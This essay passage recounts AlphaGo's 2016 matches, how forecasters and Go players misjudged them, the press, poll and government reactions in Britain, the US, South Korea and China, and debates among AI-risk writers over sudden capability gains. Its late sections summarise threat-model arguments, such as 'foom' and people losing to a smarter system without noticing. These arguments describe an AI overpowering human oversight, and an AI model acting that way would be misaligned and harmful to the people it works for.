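The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, on 10 March, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Michael Redmond, a professional who was commentating in English, called the move creative and unique, and most professionals would not have considered it. A program that only imitated people would rarely play such a move, but AlphaGo can choose an unusual move if the continuations it searches keep turning out well. Lee took an unusually long time to answer. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016),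 both sides used their full two hours. Lee resigned after 211 moves and said he had never felt ahead.

AlphaGo won the match on 12 March, in the third game. Lee attacked early and hard, and later started the kind of complicated fight that some observers thought AlphaGo might handle badly. It handled both, and Lee resigned after 176 moves.

Lee won the fourth game on 13 March. AlphaGo had a large area of influence in the centre, and commentators were giving up on Lee's position when he wedged a stone into the middle of that area on move 78. Gu Li, another ninth-dan professional, called it a "divine move" and had not seen it coming. On the next move AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent, but by move 87 the estimate had fallen sharply, and AlphaGo then played a run of very bad moves. The Go writer David Ormerod suspected that the cause was a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree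 search, which drops lines of play that look unpromising and can therefore miss a rare line that decides the game. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

The last game, on 15 March, was close. AlphaGo made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early on, recovered, and won after 280 moves.

### What people had expected

Others besides Hassabis said that AlphaGo arrived a decade early. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed such a win to be at least a decade away, and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* gave about the same figure just before the Seoul match. Toby Manning, who refereed Fan's games, told *Nature* that there had been a feeling among Go players that it would take "another 10 years or so" (reprinted in Scientific American as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*).

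The *Nature* paper gives little evidence that the result came early. Silver and colleagues cite a survey of game-playing programs from 2000, a survey of computer Go from 2002, and a *Wired* article from 2014. Anyone who said in 2002 that the win was at least a decade away was right, so only the *Wired* article is recent enough to support the claim.

Bostrom made a similar forecast in *Superintelligence*, also in 2014. He noted that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur dan a year, and wrote that at this rate they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". Readers who had learned about AI risk from the book could compare the news with this estimate. Lee's defeat came about eight years earlier than it predicted.

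Steady improvement was a reasonable assumption at the time. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a MIRI report, collected data on Go programs and found that progress in such fields usually came in small steps and was fairly smooth over the years. The older Go ratings were weak evidence, however, because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and Grace relied on estimates from the Go programmer David Fotland and from a wiki. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020), programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. AlphaGo covered the last part of that range, from strong amateur to top professional, within months of its rivals' best results.

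Other people who looked at similar trends made closer predictions. The day before the Seoul match, FLI republished an analysis by Miles Brundage, who studied forecasts of AI progress. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only a year off. Progress then slowed, so extending the trend in 2014 would probably have given a later date. In early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led work on a nearly unbeatable poker program, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was the pessimist in the *Wired* article.

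Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on computer Go, and suspected that the ten-year figure came from cherry-picked opinions. Some well-informed people were surprised, including Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, who said "we did not expect this to happen so soon" (Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go*). But Bowling's answer shows that an expert could have expected the win within a few years without knowing about AlphaGo.

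### Forecasts that moved from 20 percent to 90 percent

The best records of surprise are probabilities that people wrote down before they knew the outcome. The most quoted comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Adrian (2015) posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* on 22 December 2015. Nobody on the site seems to have known that Fan had already lost. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) puts the group's forecast at 30 percent before the news about Fan and 90 percent after it. Others who have discussed the forecast say it started at about 20 percent. The question closed on 1 March with 131 forecasters.

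The jump from 20 or 30 percent to 90 is evidence of surprise in January. A win over any ranked professional would have counted, so the jump isn't direct evidence about Lee's match, although some retellings attach the 20 percent to it. The jump also shows less surprise than a ten-year forecast would imply, because someone who gives an event a 20 to 30 percent chance each year expects to wait about three to five years for it.

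Forecasts of Lee's match came from different people, and they disagreed sharply:

| Who | Question | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Will an AI beat any ranked professional in 2016? | Before 27 January | About 20 to 30% |
| Metaculus users | The same | By 1 March | 90% |
| Good Judgment Open users | Will AlphaGo beat Lee? | 8 March | 65% |
| Two superforecasters | The same | February | 5 to 10% |
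| Members of a Go forum | Who will win, Lee or AlphaGo? | From late January | 71% of voters chose Lee, 20% AlphaGo |

Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, opened the question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) on 2 February, and it attracted 571 forecasters. AlphaGo became the favourite on 9 February, and its forecast chance of winning stayed near 65 percent until the match. The final forecast of 98 percent is not evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until AlphaGo was at least two games ahead.

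Two superforecasters on Good Judgment Open, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, disagreed with the crowd. One explained that Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two games against AlphaGo. Chess computers had needed nine years to get from beating an international master to beating Kasparov, so a similar advance in five months seemed "really ambitious". Another user replied that DeepMind had chosen the date and offered a $1 million prize, which it was unlikely to do if it expected to lose. The superforecaster didn't want to infer much from this. With hindsight, the other user's argument was better, because DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October and the forecasters did not.

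Brundage put Lee's level at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, 360 points above the version of AlphaGo that played Fan. By a rough calculation, that gap would have given the October version about an 11 percent chance of winning each game against Lee and about a 1 percent chance of winning the match. People who made AlphaGo the favourite were therefore counting on a large improvement that they could not see.

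Most Go players expected AlphaGo to lose. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win*, polled members of a Go forum, and 80 of the 113 votes went to Lee, including 29 for a 5–0 win. Some people seem to have voted late, since the poll now shows twelve votes for the exact score, but Uberdude congratulated only seven members after the match for predicting it. The share of early votes for AlphaGo was therefore probably below 20 percent. Professionals also leaned towards Lee, though Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side an even chance. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, told *Nature* that he would bet on Lee but that AlphaGo might win "within a year or two".

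After Lee Sedol lost the first two games, opinion swung too far toward AlphaGo. Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* drew 73 forecasters, who gave him a 25 percent chance of winning at least one, or about 9 percent per game. Lee then lost the third game and won the fourth.

### How much of the jump came from hardware and staff

Brundage thought AlphaGo was impressive but less of a sudden leap than the news suggested. Comparing it with Crazy Stone meant comparing a large company's project with the work of one or two people. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, some of them experts on computer Go. The largest version DeepMind tested ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, while Crazy Stone used 32 processors and no GPUs. Adding hardware without changing the method raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly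 from amateur to professional strength. Brundage also pointed out that rival programs had begun to use neural networks and were improving quickly. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

Brundage concluded that progress in methods looks smaller after accounting for hardware, data and effort, but he did not think this made AlphaGo weak. He extrapolated DeepMind's hardware results to about five minutes of thinking per move, close to the conditions in Seoul, and found that the extra time alone might bring AlphaGo up to Lee's level. Taking into account the improvements DeepMind was working on, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. The people who found the earlier result least sudden could therefore also expect the next one.

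DeepMind's own tests support the reply that the leap was still large. On a single machine with 48 processors, AlphaGo was rated 2,890 with its neural networks and 1,457 without them, below Crazy Stone's 1,929. Hardware alone cannot explain that difference, although the networks did need GPUs to run. Even with one GPU and two seconds a move, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which had five seconds. That gap, which is enough to win about four games in five, is similar to one Brundage had called slight. The largest version of Facebook's Go program used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on a single machine, but ranked only as a strong amateur.

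AlphaGo also improved greatly between October and March. Taken at face value, the 4–1 score puts it about 240 rating points above Lee, and therefore about 600 above the version that beat Fan. Five games are far too few to estimate the gap precisely, and AlphaGo had more thinking time in Seoul. Accounts of the hardware used there differ, but in some it was about the same as in October, in which case most of the gain would have come from longer thinking time and better training.

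Brundage's argument is strongest on staff and investment. Nobody had put a team like DeepMind's on Go before, and he reports that game-AI experts at a meeting about a year earlier had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. If they were right, part of the surprise in January was that a rich company had tried. The disagreement over the size of the jump lasted for years. In a later exchange published with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano still maintained that Yudkowsky overestimated it.

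### Which date counts as the news

The forecasts suggest that people who followed AI closely learned the most on 27 January, when AlphaGo's win over Fan was announced. The Metaculus forecast rose by at least 60 percentage points after the announcement, and AlphaGo was the favourite to beat Lee four weeks before they played. Someone who gave AlphaGo a 65 percent chance in early March could raise that estimate by only 35 points when it won. Open Philanthropy (2016), notes of a conversation with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, is dated 8 March, the day before the first game in Seoul. The notes already list "the recent AlphaGo victory" as an example of a new AI feat worth tracking. Unless somebody added the phrase later, it refers to the win over Fan.

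A search for any effect on researchers and funders should therefore start from 27 January. Starting on 9 March would count six weeks of reaction as part of the period before the news, making any effect look smaller than it was. The paper's 20 authors, Fan, the referee and *Nature*'s reviewers knew of the result by the end of 2015, so their decisions from that autumn could also reflect it.

Experts still learned something new from the March match. In January, Stuart Russell had said he could not yet tell whether AlphaGo's win over Fan was as big an event as Kasparov's defeat, because Lee was considerably stronger. The Seoul match was the bigger shock for the many Go professionals who had expected Lee to win.

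Lee's loss in March was far more visible to the public than Fan's in October. Fan's match was played in private and announced more than three months later, alongside a technical paper. The match against Lee was broadcast live over a week, with a $1 million prize and a result that anyone could follow. But most of the live audience was in East Asia. About 60 million people watched Chinese coverage of the first game, while the main English broadcast peaked at about 100,000 viewers. Most people in the West who knew about the match must have learned of it from the news.

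Daily or weekly figures, such as counts of newspaper articles, can separate the two dates, but annual grant totals are too coarse, and six weeks would make little difference to a foundation that takes a year to decide. The order in which groups reacted may be more informative. If capability news drove concern, researchers and funders should have started to react in February, before the public had much reason to.

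## Press, public and government reactions in 2016

Most people in the West learned of the Seoul match from the news, so any public reaction should appear first in newspapers and soon after in opinion polls. Articles about Go or about robots taking jobs don't count as concern about AI risk.

### Newspapers

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) is the longest count of AI coverage. Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid readers rated each paragraph as optimistic or pessimistic about AI and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it raised, including loss of control over AI and loss of jobs.

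The share of articles discussing AI began to climb steeply in late 2009. Over the thirty years Fast and Horvitz studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles mentioning loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years, and pessimism about AI's effect on work rose sharply. "Doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI articles from 2010 to 2015, before AlphaGo was publicly known. Fast and Horvitz also searched Reddit posts from the same period for talk of losing control and found much the same trend.

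Fast and Horvitz's figures cannot show either a spike in March 2016 or a lasting rise after it, because they are yearly totals and the 2016 data stop in May. The January announcement and the Seoul match both fall in those five months, along with everything else the newspaper covered. Articles about losing control of AI were also rare. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, even though they counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers marked it. A handful of extra articles could therefore move the figure for a whole year.

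Their measure of concern could also miss an AlphaGo effect, because it is the share of AI articles that express concern, not the number. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI in a year, and 10 mention loss of control. AlphaGo then prompts 50 more, of which 3 mention it. The number of articles mentioning loss of control rises from 10 to 13, but the share falls from 10 percent to under 9. Coverage of AlphaGo could therefore lower measured concern even as readers saw more articles about AI risk.

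Fast and Horvitz are unsure why coverage took off in 2009. They note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI scientists had discussed the long-term future of their field. The revival was progress in AI and the meeting was an organised discussion, so the start of the rise fits both the capability explanation and the ideas explanation. Horvitz co-chaired the panel that met at Asilomar, which may be why they thought of it.

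On 11 March, during the match, Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported a new British survey. The article mentioned Go only as an example of what Google got for the £400 million it paid for DeepMind. The reporter's sources on the danger were Musk and a warning Hawking gave in December 2014. This one article fits the idea that the 2014–2015 wave had given journalists people to quote and phrases to reuse, although the AFP story on the match did connect Go directly with the need to control AI.

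Two days after the match ended, Michael Szollosy, who studies attitudes to robots at the University of Sheffield, discussed the same survey in the Robohub article *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). The popular press had recently run many stories about robots replacing workers, and Szollosy attributed much of this coverage to other studies and speeches. The article does not mention AlphaGo.

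### Opinion polls

The British survey probably doesn't show how AlphaGo's victory affected public opinion, because most or all of the answers were likely collected before the first game. YouGov polled more than 2,000 people for the British Science Association and found that 60 percent expected robots and AI to mean fewer jobs within ten years, and 36 percent thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Business Insider reported these results when AlphaGo and Lee had played only two of their five games, and YouGov would have needed time before that to process the answers.

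The survey therefore can't show how the match affected opinion. Its results could reflect the January announcement, but there is no clear baseline for comparison. Fast and Horvitz cite a British Science Association survey with almost the same result and date it to 2015. Either the date is a mistake or a third of Britons may already have held this view. An American survey has the same timing problem. The Pew Research Center published *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016) on 10 March, the day of the second game, so respondents must also have answered before most of the match was played.

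Two other British polls provide a little evidence. YouGov has asked people several times since 2016 which events are most likely to wipe out humanity, and gives the results in *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). Ipsos MORI asked about machine learning about a year after the match, and Sample (2017) reported on that poll in *Artificial intelligence survey finds UK public broadly optimistic*.

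| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Science Association | Reported 11 March 2016 | Does AI threaten humanity's long-term survival? | 36% yes |
| British Science Association | Reported 11 March 2016 | Will robots and AI mean fewer jobs within ten years? | 60% yes |
| YouGov | 2016 | Which (up to three) causes of human extinction are likeliest? | 5% include robots or AI |
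| YouGov | February 2022 | The same | 7% |
| YouGov | 2016 | Should the government plan for threats from robots and AI? | 27% yes |
| YouGov | 2022 | The same | 44% yes |
| Ipsos MORI | Reported April 2017 | How do the risks of machine learning compare with its benefits? | Nearly a third say greater, 36% say balanced |

The public looked much more alarmed about AI when pollsters asked about its danger directly than when they asked people to compare it with other dangers. In the same country and the same year, 36 percent agreed that AI threatened human survival, but only 5 percent put it among the three most likely causes of extinction. Many people would agree that AI was a threat if asked, but rank it below nuclear war and climate change.

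The extinction question puts a rough limit on AlphaGo's effect, even though YouGov doesn't give the month of the 2016 poll. If YouGov asked before the match, the share of people naming AI rose by two points over a period that included both the match and the next six years of AI news. If it asked afterwards, only 5 percent named AI within months of the match. Either way, AlphaGo's victory did not convince a large part of the British public that AI might end humanity, though a question about the top three dangers could easily miss a smaller shift. Support for government planning rose by 17 points between 2016 and 2022, so some attitudes did change, but polls six years apart don't show when.

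### Westminster

Governments took up AI in the months after the Seoul match, and the timing suggests that AlphaGo may have been a cause. The link looks strongest in Britain. The House of Commons science and technology committee, whose MPs scrutinise the government's science policy, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI on 22 March 2016, a week after the last game. The committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, began her launch statement by saying that robots were "now beating humans at even the most complex games, like Go", according to Tech City News' *UK government launches AI and robotics inquiry* (2016).

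The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee later gave a different origin for its inquiry in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The MPs explained that they had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, as part of a wider check on how departments used evidence. The government could not produce one, so the committee decided to look into the subject itself. Parliament's background page, the committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, doesn't mention Go and traces the subject back to 2012, when ministers named robotics one of eight technologies in which Britain should lead.

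These accounts are compatible. The failed request could have given the MPs a reason to hold an inquiry, and the Go match could have made March 2016 a good month to announce one. The committee doesn't say when it made the request, so AlphaGo might even have prompted it. Blackwood's statement is weaker evidence of AlphaGo's influence than it seems, because a politician launching an inquiry will naturally open with whatever is in the news. She then moved on to medicine, driverless vehicles and a market she expected to be worth trillions of dollars. The inquiry's four questions were about jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues.

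The MPs received 67 written submissions, including a joint one from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, and visited DeepMind's office. Their report, published on 12 October, calls AlphaGo's win a "watershed moment" but also quotes DeepMind's evidence that the program could not yet do anything except play Go. When the MPs discussed the danger of AI more capable than people, they quoted a warning that Hawking and his co-authors had published in 2014, two years before AlphaGo's win. Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) quotes Tania Mathias, who had taken over as interim chair, using board games to illustrate how narrow AI still was.

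The committee's main proposal was a standing commission on AI to develop principles, advise ministers and encourage public debate. It also wanted methods for checking that AI systems work as intended and don't behave in unwanted ways. It criticised the government most harshly for failing to publish a digital skills strategy.

### Washington

The White House announced its own programme of public workshops on AI on 3 May 2016. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, wrote that "a series of breakthroughs" had brought new momentum and investment to the field after years of slow progress, but he didn't mention Go (reprinted in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016)). He listed jobs, safety and regulation among the policy problems, and wrote that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways".

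In the comments under *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, a reader puzzled by the timing asked whether there had been "any big news story I somehow missed". This was less than two months after the Seoul match. The reply listed Bostrom's book, the blog *Wait But Why*, Musk and the open letter, but not AlphaGo. One exchange proves very little, and the person who replied knew no more about White House decisions than the person who asked. But it suggests that some people close to the subject thought the rise in attention had begun in 2014.

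The administration held five public workshops between May and July, one of them on safety and control. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The results appeared in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 12 October, the same day as the report by the British MPs. Its short history of AI includes Deep Blue, the quiz-playing computer Watson, Siri and self-driving cars, but does not mention AlphaGo's victory in March. It dates the current wave of progress from about 2010 and illustrates that progress with falling error rates in image recognition.

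The council described the scenario in which machines improve themselves until people lose control, and noted that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to such fears. It cited the Puerto Rico conference as one of several attempts to forecast the future of AI. The 2014–2015 wave of concern had evidently reached the White House, but the council concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

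The council argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for distant dangers was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding some research on longer-term questions. This holds only if solutions for present systems also work for much more capable ones. FLI had relied on a similar assumption when awarding part of its grant money, but it did so because it thought the long-term danger was serious, while the council thought human-level AI was at least decades away.

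AlphaGo was poorly suited to changing that view. Officials asked researchers what would show that human-level AI was getting closer and heard three main answers. Some would look for a single system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, such as all the housework. Others wanted one method that could replace the separate methods used for different problems. A third answer was a program that could apply what it had learned in one area to another. A program that only played Go would count for little by any of these standards. In a footnote on past over-optimism about AI, the council warned against inferring general ability from success at one task. Anyone who took the Seoul match as a sign that human-level AI was getting closer was making that inference.

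In the American report, the greater concern was having too little AI. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, had told one of the workshops that his biggest worry was "that we do not have enough" of it. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016. Little of this spending would count as safety funding. The council recommended that agencies give priority to basic and long-term research, and it also called for a mature discipline of AI safety engineering.

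### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March, two days after Lee's last game, South Korean President Park Geun-hye announced that the government would put 1 trillion won into AI over five years. News reports put this at $840 million to $863 million, about 120 times FLI's first grant round.

According to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, Park said that South Korea was "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. None of the Western government documents from 2016 discussed here credits AlphaGo so directly.

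The money was to support a new research institute near Seoul, whose backers included Samsung, LG, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the science ministry said private companies would set up the institute and the government would then pay for its core research projects. Some academics complained that industry was getting the money, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*. Park also set up a council to overhaul the country's research system.

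*Nature*'s reporter could not tell at first whether South Korea's money was new or already set aside for AI (quoted on the news site Slashdot by schwit1, in *South Korea Commits $863 Million To AI Research After AlphaGo 'Shock'*). Schwit1's introduction to the quotation says the government "quickly accelerated its plans", which would mean that it already had some, though this is only a Slashdot user's summary. It is hard to believe that a government designed a five-year programme with several of the country's largest companies in the two days after the match, or even in the week since the first game. AlphaGo more likely brought the announcement forward and perhaps made the programme bigger, so the full trillion won is an upper limit on what the match caused.

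Ordinary Koreans seem to have been shaken, though the evidence comes from journalists, not polls. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI. It also quotes Jeong Ahram, who covered Go for the newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*, as saying that "many people drank alcohol" the night before. *Nature* described a worry about what AI could do and a separate worry, which Park's plan addressed, that South Korea was falling behind in an important industry.

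### China, Ke Jie and the 2017 plan

AlphaGo played its next famous match in late May 2017, winning all three games against Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national plan to catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

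Many people have linked AlphaGo's victories to the Chinese government's investment in AI. South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* calls Ke's defeat a "Sputnik-like moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into a space race in 1957. The best evidence for the link comes from two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI. They told The New York Times that AlphaGo's matches against Lee and Ke galvanised politicians into investing, according to an article published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2017). The professors were in a position to know, but their field was about to receive a lot of money and could benefit from a story about a national wake-up call.

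Specialists in Chinese policy have mostly emphasized factors other than AlphaGo in explaining China's 2017 AI plan. Rogier Creemers, who co-translated the plan, headed his analysis "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning" (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*). Jeffrey Ding, in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, calls it a myth that China's AI planning started with the 2017 document, because local governments and companies were already making plans. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) argue that Beijing was building on private investment already well under way and aimed its own efforts at the gaps, mainly basic theory and advanced chips. The plan's opening lines, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), mention building a first-mover advantage and attribute the new stage of AI to developments such as big data, supercomputing and the mobile internet.

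The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory of winning the global* asks whether it could be a coincidence that the plan came two months after Ke's defeat. That defeat can hardly have started the work, because officials had finished the text by 8 July, at most seven weeks after the last game, and a large state does not usually write a thirteen-year strategy that quickly. The Seoul match is a better candidate, because it came sixteen months before the plan and tens of millions of people in China had watched it. If the professors were right, AlphaGo probably made senior politicians more willing to back a national version of plans that lower officials and companies were already pursuing.

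Private investment is just as hard to attribute to the matches. In a book extract published by the Asia Society, the investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that Chinese investors answered the government's call and provided 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017. But the plan came out more than halfway through that year, so some of them must have invested before the government made its call.

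### Why news of a powerful AI need not produce fear of it

Suppose AlphaGo led South Korea, and perhaps China, to spend money on AI sooner or to increase that spending, but moved little safety funding in the West. The capability explanation could not then be defended by arguing that the result was too obscure or too technical to affect funding decisions, since it could influence a national budget within days.

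South Korea's reaction also exposes a gap in the explanation that concern about AI risk depended on news of AI progress. People could learn from AlphaGo's win that AI was more powerful than they had thought, but not what to do about it. President Park Geun-hye concluded that South Korea needed more AI, while someone who had read Bostrom might have concluded that the world needed more research on controlling it. Before the news would lead people to fund safety research, they would also have to believe that more powerful AI is more dangerous, and that belief has to come from somewhere else. The South Korean government acted on the belief that a country suffers if it falls behind in a new industry, which few politicians anywhere would dispute.

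A defender of the capability explanation can fairly object that the two sides of the comparison differ in too many ways. Lee was a national hero who had lost to a foreign company on live television, while Americans could regard the winner as American. Governments also have far more money than the foundations that paid for safety research, and can announce a plan before working out the details. Any of these differences might explain why new funding followed in one place and not in the other.

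Looking only at South Korea avoids most of these problems. The same people saw the same match there, and by *Nature*'s account they worried both about AI itself and about losing an industry. The trillion won went to an institute backed by the country's largest companies. People feared AI, but they had neither a familiar argument about catastrophe nor a list of projects that might prevent one. Western donors had had both since 2015, so news of AI progress was much more likely to lead to safety funding among them, if it can do so at all.

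## How AI researchers and risk writers interpreted the result

AI researchers and people who wrote about AI risk knew the arguments about AI catastrophe better than anyone else in the West, and many published their reactions to AlphaGo within days. The win could have changed their minds about how fast AI was improving or about how dangerous it would be once it surpassed people, and most of their comments were about speed.

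### Yudkowsky's warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, reacted on Facebook on 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. He wrote that the win was a sign that human-level AI might be close, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or self-driving cars. He added that he had said in private that a neural network playing Go far better than the trend predicted would be a warning sign, but outsiders can't check this claim.

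He argued that people learn Go largely by intuition, which comes from a general learning method in the human cortex. If neural networks could learn the same intuition, and one design could also learn many Atari games, then human intelligence might be less complicated than it seemed, and existing methods might already have captured some of its foundations. He didn't claim that deep learning alone would lead to human-level AI. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs.

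LessWrong readers argued over the post in a thread called *[Link] AlphaGo*. One objected that the argument "proves too much", because someone could have made it when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess. Search looked like the foundation of intelligence then, the reader said, and Go players presumably had the same kind of cortex as chess players. The same reader added that people can learn from a single example and cope with changing surroundings, which no neural network could do at the time. Another reader sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a machine that was superhuman at vision and Go might soon be superhuman at everything. Someone replied that a laptop also uses the same circuitry to run a spreadsheet and a video game.

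Another reader thought AlphaGo was no more informative about near-term AI than the 2012 image-recognition result. These readers had been discussing AI risk for years, and they disagreed about whether the news should shorten anyone's timelines. Yudkowsky's timelines did shorten, but he had been warning about AI risk since long before AlphaGo.

### Close games and a correction

Yudkowsky wrote a longer essay after Lee's second loss and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third game. FLI republished it on 15 March as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016). Until late in the first two games, professionals had thought the position was close or Lee was ahead. Yudkowsky suspected they had misread the board.

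AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin. If one move gives a 95 percent chance of winning by half a point and another gives a 90 percent chance of winning by twenty points, AlphaGo plays the first. People watching therefore see a close game when the result is nearly settled. Yudkowsky inferred that people in conflict with something smarter than themselves may not know they have lost until the end. They may not understand its moves even after seeing them, just as an 11th-century engineer could study a diagram of an air conditioner without seeing why it would cool a house. He did not think AlphaGo was hiding its strength, because it had trained against itself and probably had no model of human opponents.

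Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game with a run of bad moves. In a note above the republished essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the loss had surprised him and "at least partially invalidated" what he had written. The games might have looked even because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method, he wrote, and not because its play was too good for people to follow. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", a case that MIRI had not studied in much detail. He also suggested that machines might spend longer than he had expected being stronger than people but still having flaws that people can exploit.

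It isn't obvious whether a long period of that kind would make AI safer. People could learn from the failures, but they would struggle to tell a machine's mistakes from good moves that look like mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped the world would avoid such a period.

### The argument over sudden gains

Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo in an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom" that might leave people very little time to find and fix a dangerous fault. Hanson expected many companies to advance together by trading components and knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs, and had jumped far ahead of them with one big insight.

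Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that single products often improve in jumps and are often made by small, secretive teams. Whole nations grow much more steadily because their output combines the work of many teams. He argued that an AI able to do nearly every mental task in the economy would be closer in scope to a nation than to a product. A Go program has the scope of ordinary software, so a jump in Go is not unusual, even if one small team produced it. He asked anyone who disagreed to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI improve in larger and more general jumps than other software. He did not rule out a foom, but thought it had received too much attention.

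The dispute resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It used one neural network instead of AlphaGo's two. The network suggests moves, the program looks ahead to find which work best, and training makes the network more likely to suggest those moves. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play after three days. During the Seoul match, Hassabis had guessed that learning from scratch might take a few months.

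In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) called the result evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to slow any sudden gain in AI, but Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and the program had become stronger. He added that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, which makes learning by self-play possible. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

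Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He thought most real problems still required complicated combinations of tools, and that one more tool was little evidence about whether that would change. A reader objected that the same techniques had also transformed image recognition and Atari games, which made AlphaGo Zero the third or fourth case in a pattern. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view on the narrower question of whether a machine needs human knowledge to master a hard skill. That evidence covers only skills with fixed rules and a clear winner, and few jobs have either.

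Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky does, took up the question with him in September 2021, in a conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published. Christiano argued that big jumps happen mostly where few people are working, and that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and that DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

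3,200 / 200 = 16 years of ordinary progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule by 2017

He then allowed for extra hardware and for ratings that self-play inflates. Over the conversation, his estimate went from about five or six years ahead of schedule to about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger". But he still saw no big discontinuity in the step to beating the best human players.

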